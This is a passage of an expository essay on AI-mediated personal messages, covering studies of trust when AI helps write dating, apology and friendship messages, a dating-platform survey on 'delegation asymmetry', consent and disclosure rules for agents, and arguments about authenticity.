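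An AI label can also make an unkind message reflect less badly on its sender. In two studies, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025, *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*) had 399 people read messages that a fictional character had supposedly sent them. Some messages carried a note saying that AI had helped write parts of them. The note made senders seem less warm when they gave thanks or apologized, but not when they boasted or blamed the reader. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that readers treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of the sender's character, good or bad. If so, someone might be less hurt by a curt rejection if they knew that a chatbot had written it.

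### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | What people learned, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Szczuka and colleagues | Before reading: the match is an AI | No significant loss of closeness or romantic interest |
| Khadpe and colleagues | With the message: AI helped a person write it | Thanks and apologies seemed less warm |
| Schilke and Reimann | After reading: ChatGPT drafted a person's letter | Less trust |
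| Nakano and colleagues | After rating the writer: AI wrote part of the text | Lower ratings, especially for personal letters |

Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Someone who knows about the AI from the start can read the answers with that in mind. The readers in Nakano and colleagues' study had already formed an impression of a human writer and then had to revise it. Being asked the same questions twice may also have made them think their answers should change.

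But timing can't explain everything, because readers in Khadpe and colleagues' experiments saw the label with the message and rated the sender only once. A more important difference is probably whom people were judging. An AI partner that writes its own answers isn't passing off anyone else's work as its own, and nobody expects it to have struggled over them. Ana could have written to Ben herself, so he may learn something about her from her use of a chatbot.

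Another difference is that Szczuka and colleagues measured closeness and romantic interest, while Schilke and Reimann measured trust, and people can be attracted to someone they don't quite trust. The Airbnb result suggests that comparison matters too, since participants in the matchmaking study saw a single match and had no human alternative to compare it with. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* also reported a null result.

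Researchers could better test Ana's situation by telling all participants that their match is a real person. Some participants would learn that the match had used AI before they read the messages, some would learn afterwards, and the rest would never learn. Participants should then meet their matches, because a small loss of trust may disappear after a good date, or may be enough to prevent a second date if the first is slightly awkward.

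### Effort as evidence

Readers who think less of people for using AI often say that those people didn't make an effort. In the study by Nakano and colleagues, 103 explanations mentioned laziness, dependence on AI or a lack of personal input. About three-quarters of these came from readers who had been told that AI wrote at least half of the text.

Effort matters most when a message is supposed to show that the sender cares. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) argues that a good apology needs an accurate understanding of what went wrong and some sign of effort. A polished apology used to be evidence of both. The paper cites a 2023 study by Glikson and Asscher, in which people found an apology less sincere and were less likely to forgive when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling or grammar had neither effect.

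Chatbots can make a thoughtful apology weaker evidence that the sender is sorry. Suppose Ana's sister thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana is sorry, and that without chatbots, 80% of people who are sorry would write a thoughtful apology, as would 20% of people who aren't. A thoughtful apology from Ana would then raise her sister's estimate to 80%. If chatbots increase those shares to 95% and 70%, the same apology would raise it only to about 58% (0.95 ÷ 1.65). Khadpe and colleagues use a similar ratio to measure how much a message reveals about its sender, based on how likely readers think a warm or a cold person would be to write that way.

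If Ana's sister can't tell who used a chatbot, the 58% applies to everyone's apologies. Ana could spend an evening writing hers without one and still get less credit for it than she would have ten years ago.

Friends also react to a lack of effort. The Lantern reports that Bingjie Liu and colleagues asked 208 people to imagine exchanging messages with a close friend called Taylor about one of three situations, such as a birthday or a need for support. Participants thought Taylor had made less effort when AI helped with the message than when Taylor wrote it alone, according to Ohio State University's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023).

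A 2023 study by Liu at Ohio State University, published in the *Journal of Social and Personal Relationships*, found no significant difference between help from another person and help from AI in their effects on perceived effort or satisfaction with the friendship. The study may have been too small to detect a modest difference, but it suggests that recipients minded a friend handing over the writing more than they minded whether a person or an AI did it. Nakano and colleagues' study of letters to friends is the closest thing to a newer test of this result. Its findings are consistent with Liu's, although it didn't include help from another human.

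Using AI can also look like extra effort. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) is an interview study of people who used AI for advice on communication. Most took it as a sign that the other person cared about the relationship when someone did the same with them in mind. One woman nearly cried when she found out that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. A few disliked the idea of others using AI this way, and one called it a "shortcut".

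This fits the idea that people care about effort. Her mother consulted the AI while also trying to reach her daughter, whereas someone who sends an unread draft has used it to avoid trying. The interviewees may be unusually tolerant, since they all used AI this way. Even so, Ana would probably do better to tell her sister "I asked ChatGPT how to say this without making excuses", if that is true, than "ChatGPT wrote this".

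Readers can also misjudge how much effort a message took. Ohio State University describes research in which people often worked harder on refining AI-assisted messages than on writing by themselves. Participants in Röttger and colleagues' study, by contrast, left most of the AI-written paragraphs unchanged, perhaps because they cared less about a paragraph on politics for strangers. Ben sees only the finished message, so he can't tell whether Ana spent half an hour or ten seconds on it.

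Some of the effort of writing a message isn't worth preserving. *PeerPen* (2026) tested an AI writing assistant for people who answer requests for support in online mental health communities. It made replies easier to write, and the researchers point out that difficulty finding the right words can stop people from replying at all. But even participants who found the replies helpful worried about whether they were genuine, and about how someone in distress would react to learning that AI had helped. Participants' sense that a reply was their own depended more on who had started and directed the writing than on how much text the AI supplied.

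### The sender's dilemma

Ben may trust Ana less if she tells him that a chatbot helped with her messages, and less still if she keeps quiet and he finds out. Of the experiments described here, only the Arizona ones measured both outcomes, and trust fell further after discovery. Schilke told Ober that exposure by a third party was "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". Schilke and Reimann therefore suggest in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that being upfront may be the better policy.

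Those experiments concerned work and study, where people have different reasons to care about AI use than they do in personal relationships. None of the dating or friendship studies compares how recipients react when the sender admits using AI with how they react when they discover it themselves. In the study by Nakano and colleagues, readers learned about the AI from the researchers, which is closer to a discovery, but the invented writers had not hidden anything from them.

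For someone who cares only about being trusted, whether it is better to admit using AI depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose Ben's trust in Ana would fall by 10 points if she admitted that AI writes her messages, and by 25 if he discovered it himself. Staying silent loses her less trust on average as long as the chance of discovery is below 40%. If each AI-written message has a 2% chance of revealing her AI use, the chance of discovery reaches 40% after about 25 messages. Silence may therefore be the better choice for someone who sends a few openers to a stranger, but on average it loses more trust for someone who hopes to keep writing to the same person for years.

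A recipient has an interest in knowing that AI wrote a message even if they would never have found out. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) presented 727 people with hypothetical uses of AI in texts such as cover letters, tutorials and stories. People who imagined themselves as readers thought disclosure more necessary than people who imagined themselves as writers. The gap could be widest where disclosure matters most, because when the writer had let the AI take the lead, readers thought disclosure more necessary but writers thought it less necessary.

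How much effort the writer had put in made no significant difference to these answers. Readers may use effort to judge the writer but have other reasons for wanting to know about the AI. For instance, they thought disclosure was more necessary when the AI had contributed something the writer could not have produced alone. A dater who can't write a joke might therefore owe a match more explanation than one who could have written the same joke but was short of time.

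Ana may also not have earned the trust she loses by telling Ben. If a chatbot has made her seem more confident and friendly than she is, as it did for the writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, Ben's lower opinion of her after she tells him could be more accurate. But he could also overcorrect and decide that she never meant any of it.

The evidence is mixed on whether Ana would lose less of Ben's trust by describing the help as minor. Spelling and grammar corrections did no harm in the apology study, but saying that AI had only proofread the work still reduced trust in the Arizona experiments. Readers may not believe that the AI only proofread. Ana could show Ben her original, nervous message about the canal so that he could compare the two.

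She also has to decide when to tell him. If she admits it in her first message, that could easily be the most memorable thing Ben knows about her. By the third dinner he knows her better, so he may care less about what a chatbot did in the first week, unless he starts to wonder why she waited.

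## Asking recipients before an agent contacts them

*Receiving consent* is a recipient's agreement to hear from, or talk with, another person's agent. If Ana's agent writes to Ben and she doesn't tell him until their third dinner, he can no longer decline to talk to it, as he could have if she or the dating app had asked him first. How much receiving consent matters depends on how many people would refuse, and the best evidence on this comes from users of Fledge.Love, a dating platform.

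### Seven questions about agents

In November and December 2025, Fledge.Love showed active users mock-ups of an agent that would message their matches for them, with settings for its tone and for whether it started conversations or only replied. Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues analysed answers from the 2,617 respondents in *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026).

Four of the seven questions put respondents in Ana's position. They gave their first reaction to the idea, said how they felt about configuring the agent and whether they would let it talk to a potential partner while they were away, and rated the product from 1 to 10. The other three put them in Ben's position, and they said how they would feel if someone's agent responded to them, if two agents looked for common interests before the people joined in, and if people and agents shared a group chat.

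The comparison rests mainly on two questions, whose exact wording appears in *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026). When asked about using their own agent, people could answer that they wanted to try it, might try it, or didn't want an agent responding for them. When asked about someone else's agent, they could answer that they would engage, might engage, or would react negatively, or they could choose "That's weird, I only want to chat with a real person".

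Of the respondents, 40.7% were more willing to use their own agent than to engage with someone else's, and only 2.1% were less willing. The rest gave equivalent answers to both questions, including 36.1% who rejected both kinds of agent. The gap between willingness to use an agent and willingness to engage with one is called the *delegation asymmetry*. The same people answered both questions, so the gap can't come from differences between two groups of respondents.

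### What the thresholds mean

To measure the gap, Leshchikova and colleagues used a *graded response model*, a standard tool for questions with ordered answers. It assumes that each person has some underlying receptivity to agents, θ, and that some answers take more receptivity than others. The probability that a person gives answer *k* or a more favourable one is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*ₖ)))

The threshold *b*ₖ is the receptivity at which this probability reaches 50%, and *a* reflects how sharply the question separates people below the threshold from people above it. An average person has a θ of 0, and one unit of θ is one standard deviation.

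With the fitted values of *a*, an average user has an 83% chance of being at least open to using an agent and a 29% chance of being at least open to talking with someone else's. The chance of being at least open reaches 50% at a receptivity of −0.38 for using an agent and +0.32 for talking with someone else's. The thresholds for the firmest answers, "I want to try it" and "I would engage", are further apart, at 0.38 and 1.39.

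The model fits best when each person has separate scores for sending and receiving, although the two scores correlate at 0.92. So people who are keener than most to send an agent are usually also keener to hear from one, but it takes more enthusiasm to accept hearing from an agent than to send one.

The two questions differ in more than who owns the agent, which may explain some of the gap. The question about the respondent's own agent describes it talking to a potential partner "while you are away", which suggests a benefit. The question about someone else's agent mentions no benefit and offers two ways to refuse instead of one. Leshchikova and colleagues propose an experiment that would keep the wording the same and vary only the role.

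An earlier study found a small difference in the opposite direction. Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, asked 765 Americans about AI tools that alter a person's text, voice or video. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents rated the acceptability of other people's use of these tools at 57.6 and of their own use at 52.9. But Ben may find it acceptable for Ana to use an agent and still not want to talk to it, since she controls the agent and saves time by using it, and he gets neither benefit.

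### Who wants agents

Leshchikova and colleagues sorted respondents into four groups by their answers. About 31% rejected agents on every question, 19% were enthusiastic throughout, and 25% were lukewarm. The remaining 26% were *asymmetric delegators*: 98% of them wanted to try or might try their own agent, but only 10% firmly said they would engage with someone else's.

Women were less receptive than men, by 0.38 standard deviations for sending and 0.30 for receiving. They were also more likely to reject agents throughout (36% of women, compared with 29% of men). The two main questions worked equally well for both sexes, so the gap probably reflects a real difference in attitude.

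People whose matches seldom turned into conversations were more receptive, as were those who felt bad about it. Russian-speaking respondents most often explained a stalled conversation by saying they were waiting for the other person to make the first move. An agent could help some of these people and their matches by saying hello when both are waiting.

Users were much more interested in AI that did not take part in their conversations. In a second Fledge.Love survey of 2,894 people in spring 2026, about 80% were interested in an AI-written description of themselves and a match as a couple, and 79% in an AI summary of their profile, compared with 62% for tips on what to write to a match.

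### A thousand possible contacts

Leshchikova and colleagues then estimated how many agent contacts people would welcome under different rules. Let *S* be the users whom a rule allows to deploy agents, and *R* the users whom those agents may contact. If senders and recipients meet at random, the share of pairs in which an agent makes contact and the recipient engages is

V(*S*, *R*) = E[*p*ᵢ(deploy) × 1{*i* in *S*}] × E[*p*ⱼ(engage) × 1{*j* in *R*}]

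The *p* terms are the model's estimates of how likely each person is to choose the favourable answer. The 1{…} terms equal 1 for people the rule includes and 0 for everyone else, and E is the average over all users.

On the strict reading, which counts only the firmest answers as a yes, the average chance that a sender deploys an agent is 0.38, and the average chance that a recipient engages with it is 0.116. Across 1,000 directed pairs, where Ana writing to Ben counts separately from Ben writing to Ana, unrestricted agents would make about 380 contacts. Recipients would welcome about 44 of them (0.38 × 0.116 × 1,000).

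Some of the other 336 contacts would reach people who said they might engage, so not all of them are unwanted. The paper's softer estimate counts each "might" as half a yes, which raises the average chance of engaging to 0.256. This implies that about 28% of people answered "might", so roughly 106 of the 336 contacts would reach someone in that group and 230 would reach someone who had said no.

| Rule | Agent contacts | Welcomed | Not clearly welcomed |
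|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 380 | 44 | 336 |
| Only users who would accept agents may deploy them | about 170 | 20 | about 150 |
| Agents may contact only the most receptive quarter | 95 | 37 | 58 |

Without restrictions, everyone who wants an agent can use one, including the asymmetric delegators, and recipients who dislike agents have to deal with them. Women would fare worse than men, receiving more contacts and welcoming fewer of them. In 1,000 pairs with a male sender and a female recipient, men's agents would make about 420 contacts, of which women would welcome 35. With the roles reversed, women's agents would make about 310, of which men would welcome 42.

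The second rule lets people use agents to contact others only if they would accept contact from agents themselves, which seems fair because it is reciprocal. It stops 65% of likely deployers, mainly the asymmetric delegators. Ben would hear from fewer agents, but because the rule selects senders and not recipients, the share of contacts that recipients welcome stays at 11.6%. People who like agents lose more than half of the contacts they would have welcomed. The rule would also deny an agent to someone who finds writing very hard but prefers to hear from people directly. And if a platform relied on users' own word, Ana could say she accepts agents and then ignore every one that wrote to her.

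Routing contacts to the most receptive quarter of users works much better for recipients. It preserves 37 of the 44 welcomed contacts and cuts the others from 336 to 58. Excluding only the less receptive half would prevent 190 contacts, of which about one would have been welcomed. However, senders can reach fewer people through their agents. If Ana wants to have dinner with Ben, a stranger who likes agents is no substitute. She has to write to Ben herself if he is outside the permitted group, which is a fairly small sacrifice.

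The calculation assumes that blocked contacts disappear. If the agents sent all 380 contacts to the most receptive quarter, each person in it would receive four times as many and might lose patience. *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulated market in which customers' agents wrote to contractors. When every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests and their response rate fell from 48% to 2%. Charging a price solved most of the problem in the simulation. In dating, a fee would discourage mass messaging, but it would reflect how much Ana wanted to reach Ben, or how much money she had, not whether he wanted to hear from her agent.

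### How far to trust the numbers

The survey measured people's stated reactions to mock-ups, not their behavior when an agent wrote to them. Ben might say he would refuse and then enjoy a good conversation, or say yes out of curiosity and tire of agents within a week. The question he answered was also about an agent that "responded" to him, which suggests he had written first, and he might feel differently about an agent that approached him.

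All the respondents used one platform and chose to answer an in-app prompt. Only 232 of the 2,617 filled in the English form, including 36 women who gave their age. At the same level of receptivity, English-form respondents were more likely to reject someone else's agent outright. This could reflect culture, translation or the kind of person who uses the app in English, but the sample is too small to tell which.

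Real daters also don't pair up at random. Lehmann, Terrier and Lalive (2023), in *Costs and Benefits of Congestion in Two-Sided Markets*, found that some women on a dating platform attracted far more interest than they could handle, which slowed matching for men. If agents also concentrated on popular women, recipients would probably welcome a smaller share of contacts than the table suggests. But the proposed agent would write only to matches, who have already shown some interest, which could raise the share.

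Two of the four people behind the analysis, Daria Leshchikova and Valerii Klimov, work for the company that runs Fledge.Love, and they helped design the surveys. The two academics ran the analysis independently, and the data are public. A company that hoped to sell agents would have little reason to exaggerate recipients' dislike of them, but it might welcome evidence that scoring its users could solve the problem.

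The figures could therefore be quite different for another app or country. But on the strict reading, people were about three times as likely to want their own agent as to welcome someone else's, so recipients would still be more reluctant than senders even if the figures had fairly large errors.

### What receiving consent should contain

Ben needs a setting that controls whether agents may contact him, with more options than on and off. For example, he might let Ana's agent compare calendars with his but not ask him about his divorce. Respondents were more open to two agents chatting first than to another person's agent talking to them. The threshold for at least finding the idea funny enough to watch was −0.36, but finding it funny doesn't mean agreeing to it.

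What the agent tells Ben matters too. In *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 169 people judged messages that shared private information. Overall, they were not significantly more or less likely to accept a message if an AI sent it. But when a message shared the sender's own private information and fully identified the sender, recipients were 28–30 percentage points less likely to accept it if an AI agent sent it. Ben may be happy for an agent to suggest Friday but uncomfortable if it tells him about Ana's therapy. Three choices would probably cover most recipients' preferences: no agents, agents for practical arrangements only, or agents for any conversation.

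The default matters because many people never change their settings. Suppose half of users never do, and the other half choose what they want. If the default blocks agents, the 1,000 pairs produce 22 contacts, all of them welcome. If the default allows agents, they produce all 44 welcome contacts, plus 168 that recipients had not clearly agreed to. Blocking by default therefore prevents those 168 but loses 22 welcome ones. A platform could recover some of the 22 by asking everyone once, in plain words, and treating no answer as a no. It should also make sure that Ben is not penalized for refusing. If people who block agents get fewer introductions, some will accept agents only to avoid missing out on them.

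Someone who refuses to talk to an agent may still want to talk to its owner. Ben should be able to say, "I'd rather hear from Ana", and the agent should stop and tell her. Otherwise, his only way to refuse the agent may be to unmatch Ana, whom he would like to meet. Ana may be slow to reply, since she wanted an agent partly to save time, but Ben would learn something useful from that too.

Ben should also be able to change his mind, about Ana's agent or about all agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that other agents may carry on as if consent were still in effect, and that later recipients of the data may already have stored it. If Ben tells Ana's agent to stop, the agent should tell any booking or calendar agent it has involved, and delete what it no longer needs. Agreeing to chat about dinner doesn't mean agreeing to let the agent keep the transcript. According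 to *Anumati* (2026), the usual checks on whether one agent may use another's services don't determine what it may store afterwards.

*Anumati* also reports that agents currently ignore even basic signals to stay away, so a preference on Ben's profile won't protect him if each agent decides for itself whether to respect it. The app, or Ben's own software, would have to block the message before it reached him. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026) tests a version of this among AI agents, in which the recipient controls its inbox by deciding what to read, which senders get priority and what a reply may reveal.

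Companies already decide who may write to whom. Bumble was known for having women send the first message, but it dropped the rule in September 2026, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Sep '26)* (2026). A company that introduces a setting for agents can also remove it. Ana's sister has no such setting because Ana reaches her by text message, so Ana has to ask her, "Do you mind if my assistant sorts out the date with you?"

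### Why consent needs disclosure

If Ana's agent writes as Ana, Ben can't refuse it, ask for the human or withdraw, because he won't know that there is an agent. Even if he has blocked every agent on the app, he would see an ordinary message under her name, and people recognise AI writing little better than chance. The agent therefore has to identify itself to the app before it contacts him, so that the app can apply his setting, and to Ben in its first message at the latest.

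People don't necessarily think about whether AI use is disclosed until someone raises it. Purcell and colleagues asked 477 people in the UK to rate the acceptability of both open and secret use of AI tools. Respondents rated open use 3.41 out of 5 and secret use 2.72. In the American survey, each person was asked about only one kind, and the difference was about 3 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. Platforms may therefore hear few demands for disclosure, even from people who would object to secrecy if they thought about it.

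A setting that effectively blocks agents also makes it more tempting to disguise them. If most people block agents, one that poses as its owner can reach far more people than one that is disclosed. A dating company can label the agents it supplies, but labeling an outside agent that has Ana's password and types into her account will be much harder, so Ben has to rely partly on her honesty.

### When a score replaces the question

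A platform might prefer to predict Ben's answer rather than ask him. Leshchikova and colleagues tested this by hiding people's answers about whether they would engage with someone else's agent, then estimating their receptivity from the other six answers and some background facts. In the quarter with the highest estimates, 37.9% had said they would engage, and in the lowest quarter nobody had. Background facts such as age and gender predicted little by themselves. The researchers expect that a live app could use signs in people's behaviour instead of the survey answers.

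The score works well for identifying people whom agents should leave alone, but it can't replace consent. Even in the top quarter of scores, most people had not said they would engage. If the app can ask Ben six questions to calculate his score, it can also ask whether an agent may contact him. If it infers his attitude from his behavior instead, he hasn't agreed to be contacted.

The same score could also help a company take advantage of people. Those who score highest tend to be people who feel bad because their matches don't reply. A company that earns more when people keep using its app could offer them a paid agent just after another conversation ends. It could also send them the agents that everyone else has blocked, so that a lonely user suddenly seems popular. Leshchikova and colleagues warn against aiming agents at frustrated users, but defend routing because it follows the recipient's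 preference. That defence is weaker if Ben accepts agents only because people have stopped answering him.

A company could avoid most of this by using the score only to block agents. It could stop an agent from contacting Ben if he seemed unlikely to want the contact, even if his setting allowed it. It would never use a high score to send him more agents than he had agreed to or to choose when to try to sell him one.

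## Whether AI-written words can be authentic

Ben can use a setting to refuse contact with Ana's agent, but it won't cover messages that a chatbot drafts and Ana sends herself. Whether those messages are really hers depends on what makes a person's words authentic. People usually judge by one of four standards: whether the sender wrote the words, whether she means them, whether she put effort or attention into them, and whether they give a true picture of the person the recipient will meet.

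If Ana writes to her sister without help and means what she says, her letter will probably pass on all four. The standards disagree about other cases, some of them much older than AI:

| Case | Did the sender write it? | Does the sender mean it? | Did it cost effort or attention? | Is the picture of the sender true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting card with a printed verse | No, and nobody thinks so | Yes, if it fits | A little | Yes |
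| Friend supplies a line for a date | No | Yes, if the sender agrees with it | Some | For one line, but not for a month of them |
| Software translates a letter | The thoughts but not the words | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the reader assumes fluency |
| Chatbot writes an apology | No | Perhaps | Often very little | Not if the sender hasn't understood the offence |
| AI phones a parent every day | No | The child never hears the words | Little, once it is set up | Yes, if the parent knows what is calling |

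### Writing and thinking

*Authenticity*, an online lesson from The Bullshit Machines, advises against using a language model to write a love note or a condolence letter. It argues that people who pass off a machine's words as their own make their apologies less sincere. Santa Clara University's *Beautiful Handwritten Letters Dot Com* asks how hiring a letter writer differs from buying a printed card. One answer is that people who send a card aren't passing off the verse as their own, because everyone knows they didn't write it. Translation is also a problem for a strict rule that senders must choose their own words, since a translator chooses every word of a translated letter and it still seems to be the original writer's.

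The Prindle Institute (2023) discusses a university letter that led to an apology because ChatGPT had helped write it. According to the essay, the lack of a human author is probably not the main concern, since someone in the administration normally drafts such letters anyway. Ana's sister has more reason to care who the author is, because she wants an apology from one particular person.

In *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, Battisti (2025) imagines Jamie, who pastes messages from a partner, Kia, into ChatGPT during an argument, reviews the suggested replies and sends them. The replies express Jamie's intentions better than Jamie could, and the couple make up. Battisti thinks Jamie has still wronged Kia. He argues that secrecy can't be the whole problem, because Kia might be unhappy even if Jamie told her. Lack of effort can't be the whole problem either, since some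 people resolve arguments easily and nobody blames them, and Jamie may even have used ChatGPT out of commitment to the relationship.

Battisti argues that partners owe it to each other to do some things themselves. Someone who promised to mow the lawn can pay a gardener, because only the result matters. But someone whose partner is grieving can't send even a good psychologist to do the comforting. Battisti thinks the same is true of apologies. For Kia to recognise Jamie's apology as authentic, Jamie must go through the thinking and feeling that produce it, and it must fit the character Jamie has shown in the relationship. A chatbot trained on Jamie's old messages could imitate that character, but Jamie still wouldn't have done the thinking.

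This version of authorship also gives sensible results in the other cases. Battisti accepts translation and grammar checks, which leave the thinking to the sender. A friend can help Ana think by asking why her sister is upset, but a friend who dictates the reply does the thinking for her. Battisti concedes that the dictated reply has the same fault as Jamie's, although a chatbot is easier to ask than a friend and always available.

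His argument about disclosure is less convincing. He says that what partners owe each other in person depends on what they reasonably expect. If Kia is happy for Jamie to use ChatGPT in arguments, Jamie no longer seems to owe her an unaided apology. Asking her first could therefore prevent damage that telling her afterwards may not repair.

### Having a feeling and finding the words

Many people who use AI for personal messages think the words are authentic if they mean them. Wang and Luppi call what these people delegate *articulation labor*, the work of putting a feeling into words that the other person can take in. They distinguish it from the work of having the feeling, which nobody can do for someone else. In the public accounts they collected, one user insisted that "the feelings are mine" and that AI only helped with the wording. Another compared using AI to picking out a nice greeting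 card. Others rejected the distinction, including one who wrote that an apology someone needs AI to write "isn't really coming from you".

Wang and Luppi point out that an apology does more than report a feeling, because saying sorry is part of apologising. Ana may have been sorry all week, but she hasn't apologised to her sister until she says so.

People can easily decide that they mean something only after an AI has written it for them. Suppose a chatbot drafts a message from Ana to her sister that says, "I made your birthday about my work." Ana finds this apt and sends it, though it had never occurred to her. She may have learned something true about herself, or she may just have liked the sentence. One test is whether she could explain it if her sister rang to ask what she meant.

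Some daters say that AI makes them more authentic. Lennart Ante, a professor at Constructor University, interviewed 23 people who had used language models for profiles or messages, and 22 who suspected or had confirmed that a match had done so, according to the university's *Love at first prompt?* (2026). Most of the senders rejected the label of cheater, Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* reports. One, who called herself "great in person but terrible at texting", said the AI translated thoughts she already had. A non-native English speaker wanted matches to judge personality rather than phrasing. Ante calls this use of AI to help people express their inner selves *prosthetic authenticity*. Other senders made no such claim and saw early dating as a numbers game and AI as a quick way to get to the date.

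The claim about inner selves is hard to check because only senders have access to their own. Battisti avoids basing obligations on a "true self" partly for this reason. There is also some reason to doubt the claim. Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers in general seem friendlier and more confident, and it is unlikely that all of them were really like that. But the woman who is terrible at texting may well be right about herself. Researchers could test this by showing her friends messages she wrote alone and messages she wrote with AI, and asking which sound more like her.

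### Attention and effort

The philosopher Evan Selinger objected to outsourced affection long before ChatGPT existed. In *Is using a dating assistant creepy?* (2014), he criticised a service that let men pay wingmen to handle their online dating. He argued that the personal time and touch people put into an activity convey attention and care.

*Today's Apps Are Turning Us Into Sociopaths* (Selinger, 2014) describes BroApp, which sent scheduled texts to a user's partner and came with 12 ready-made messages. Users could set "no bro zones", such as the partner's home, where the app would switch off because an automatic text would give them away. Selinger allowed that BroApp might be a parody. Even so, it is a useful example of how a sincere message can still mislead. A man may mean "thinking of you" when he schedules it on Monday, but he may not be thinking of his partner when it arrives on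 Thursday.

Selinger also wrote about Romantimatic, an app that reminded people to contact the person they loved and offered pre-set messages, according to *Love's Labor Outsourced*, a post on the blog The Frailest Thing. The reminder prompts the user to think about their partner, but the pre-set message lets them stop thinking about them a second later. *Troubles We Must Not Refuse*, from the same blog, argues that some means can't be replaced with more efficient ones without undermining the end. If a message is meant to show that Ana was thinking of someone, thinking of them is part of writing it.

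Attention is a better standard than effort. Ana could spend an hour regenerating an apology to her sister while thinking only about how to win the quarrel, or she could write two honest lines in a minute because she had finally understood what had upset her sister. The experiments found that recipients think less of messages that seem to have taken little effort, but they may be treating effort as a sign of attention.

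Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) examines Selinger's argument that relying too much on such technology may also corrode the sender's virtue. A person who never has to remember their partner could become worse at remembering them. The examples of the apps don't establish this prediction about how people change. Someone who had never learned to apologise might instead learn how from a chatbot's drafts.

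### Daily calls to a parent

Some services go beyond drafting and talk to a relative in the user's place. For $29.90 a month, inTouch phones the user's elderly parent, chats about the parent's day and hobbies, and sends the user a summary that includes the parent's mood. Cox (2025), in *I Tested The AI That Calls Your Elderly Parents*, tried it on a test phone with an imaginary grandfather and found that it worked as advertised. AloneAssist, a similar service, opened to US families in May 2026 at $14.99 a month. Its announcement, carried by Age in Place Tech, lists four competitors.

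When Cox asked his own mother about the calls, she said they sounded like an automated cold call and that she "would feel terrible" because her child couldn't be bothered to phone. According to a feature reposted by CCStartup, Heliette, a 90-year-old inTouch customer in France, told the AI about her wartime childhood and found it kind and non-judgemental. One happy customer in a favourable article is weak evidence. Even if Heliette does enjoy the calls, Cox's mother could still be right, because enjoying a conversation with an AI is different from hearing from one's child.

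Under Battisti's distinction, a service can check that a parent is safe, just as it can mow the lawn. But a parent's wish to hear from a daughter is like wanting comfort from a partner, and an AI can't satisfy it, however well it talks, because it isn't the daughter. The founder of inTouch, Vassili Le Moigne, seems to agree. He told Cox that he visits his 88-year-old mother every two weeks and wants the calls to complement contact with family. He also refused to let the AI imitate a relative's voice.

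The company suggests a less careful introduction, in which the child says that a service called inTouch will ring every day to check that their mother is fine and "have a little chat". The script leaves out the AI and the report on her mood. A mother who heard only this could reasonably expect a person to call.

### The person who turns up

For someone about to go on a first date, the most practical standard is whether the messages give a fair idea of the other person. By this standard, Ana can use a translation, a friend's joke or a chatbot's draft, as long as Ben can recognise her at dinner as the person he has been writing to. Ante's senders often feared that they wouldn't match their messages in person. One compared preparing for a date to cramming for an exam about a fake version of himself.

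A Guardian feature quoted in NextDraft's *Cyrano Thyself* describes such a date. The man stumbled through small talk, and the woman felt she was "sitting opposite someone I'd never even spoken to". Nerves can also make people who write all their own messages stumble, so a dull first date proves little. But Ben has more reason to feel misled if Ana's conversation never starts to sound like her texts.

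This standard is less useful once two people know each other well. In one thread that Wang and Luppi collected, a wife discovered that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and every apology over several months. She presumably knew what he was like from living with him, but she was wrong about what he had done for her, because she thought he had come up with the words himself.

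### A third party only one partner knows about

Wang and Luppi use the term *covert triad* for a relationship that looks like it is between two people, but in which an AI helps to shape what one of them says and only that person knows. The idea comes from the sociologist Georg Simmel, who thought that intimacy depends on what two people share with each other and nobody else. Adding a third party makes mediation, alliances and secrets possible. An AI creates a triad if it interprets the partner or proposes what to say and why, but a spelling checker doesn't. A couple's therapist is also a third party, though both partners know the therapist is there.

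People reacted differently when they discovered the AI. One felt "tricked and betrayed" after being vulnerable with a man whose replies came from an AI. In the thread about the cards, the top commenter objected mainly to the lying. Another woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but she decided it showed that "he cared", and it led to some difficult conversations they needed to have. Some users said their partners were reassured when told about the AI, because they saw an effort to get the message right.

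One couple, stuck in a recurring argument about chores, openly used ChatGPT's voice mode together and asked it to translate each side to the other. The woman found this "weirdly helpful" because neither of them had to be the bad guy.

Recipients in Ante's study described feeling "violated" and "duped". One man fell for the way a woman expressed herself, then learned that it was scripted. Some recipients added a typo or slang to see whether their match would copy it. Ante uses *Cyrano effect* to describe how AI separates the author of a message from its sender and how this affects trust on both sides. Constructor University says the study supports optional, verifiable disclosure, since a ban would be hard to enforce and could penalise people with language barriers or anxiety.

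Neither study can show how common these reactions are. Negative responses to disclosure far outnumbered positive ones in Wang and Luppi's collection, but their search terms favoured accounts of difficulty and discovery, and people who feel betrayed have more reason to post. Only 26 of the 131 items came from receiving partners, while 62 came from users. The rest were commentary, journalism, advice, satire and promotion. Some of Ante's recipients only suspected AI use, so they may have been describing people who wrote their own messages.

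The interviews also can't show that AI caused a date to fail, or how two people in the same conversation would each describe it, because the senders and recipients were separate groups. Ante's sample does not include people who received AI-written messages and never suspected it. Both studies draw mainly on Western sources. Wang and Luppi note that the expectation that partners put their feelings into their own words is partly cultural, so the sense of betrayal may be weaker elsewhere.

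### When hidden help becomes a material deception

A deception is material if it affects what the deceived person decides to do. Ben might go to dinner with Ana, have sex with her or commit to her partly because of messages he wrongly thinks she wrote. Philosophers have mostly discussed material deception in relation to sex.

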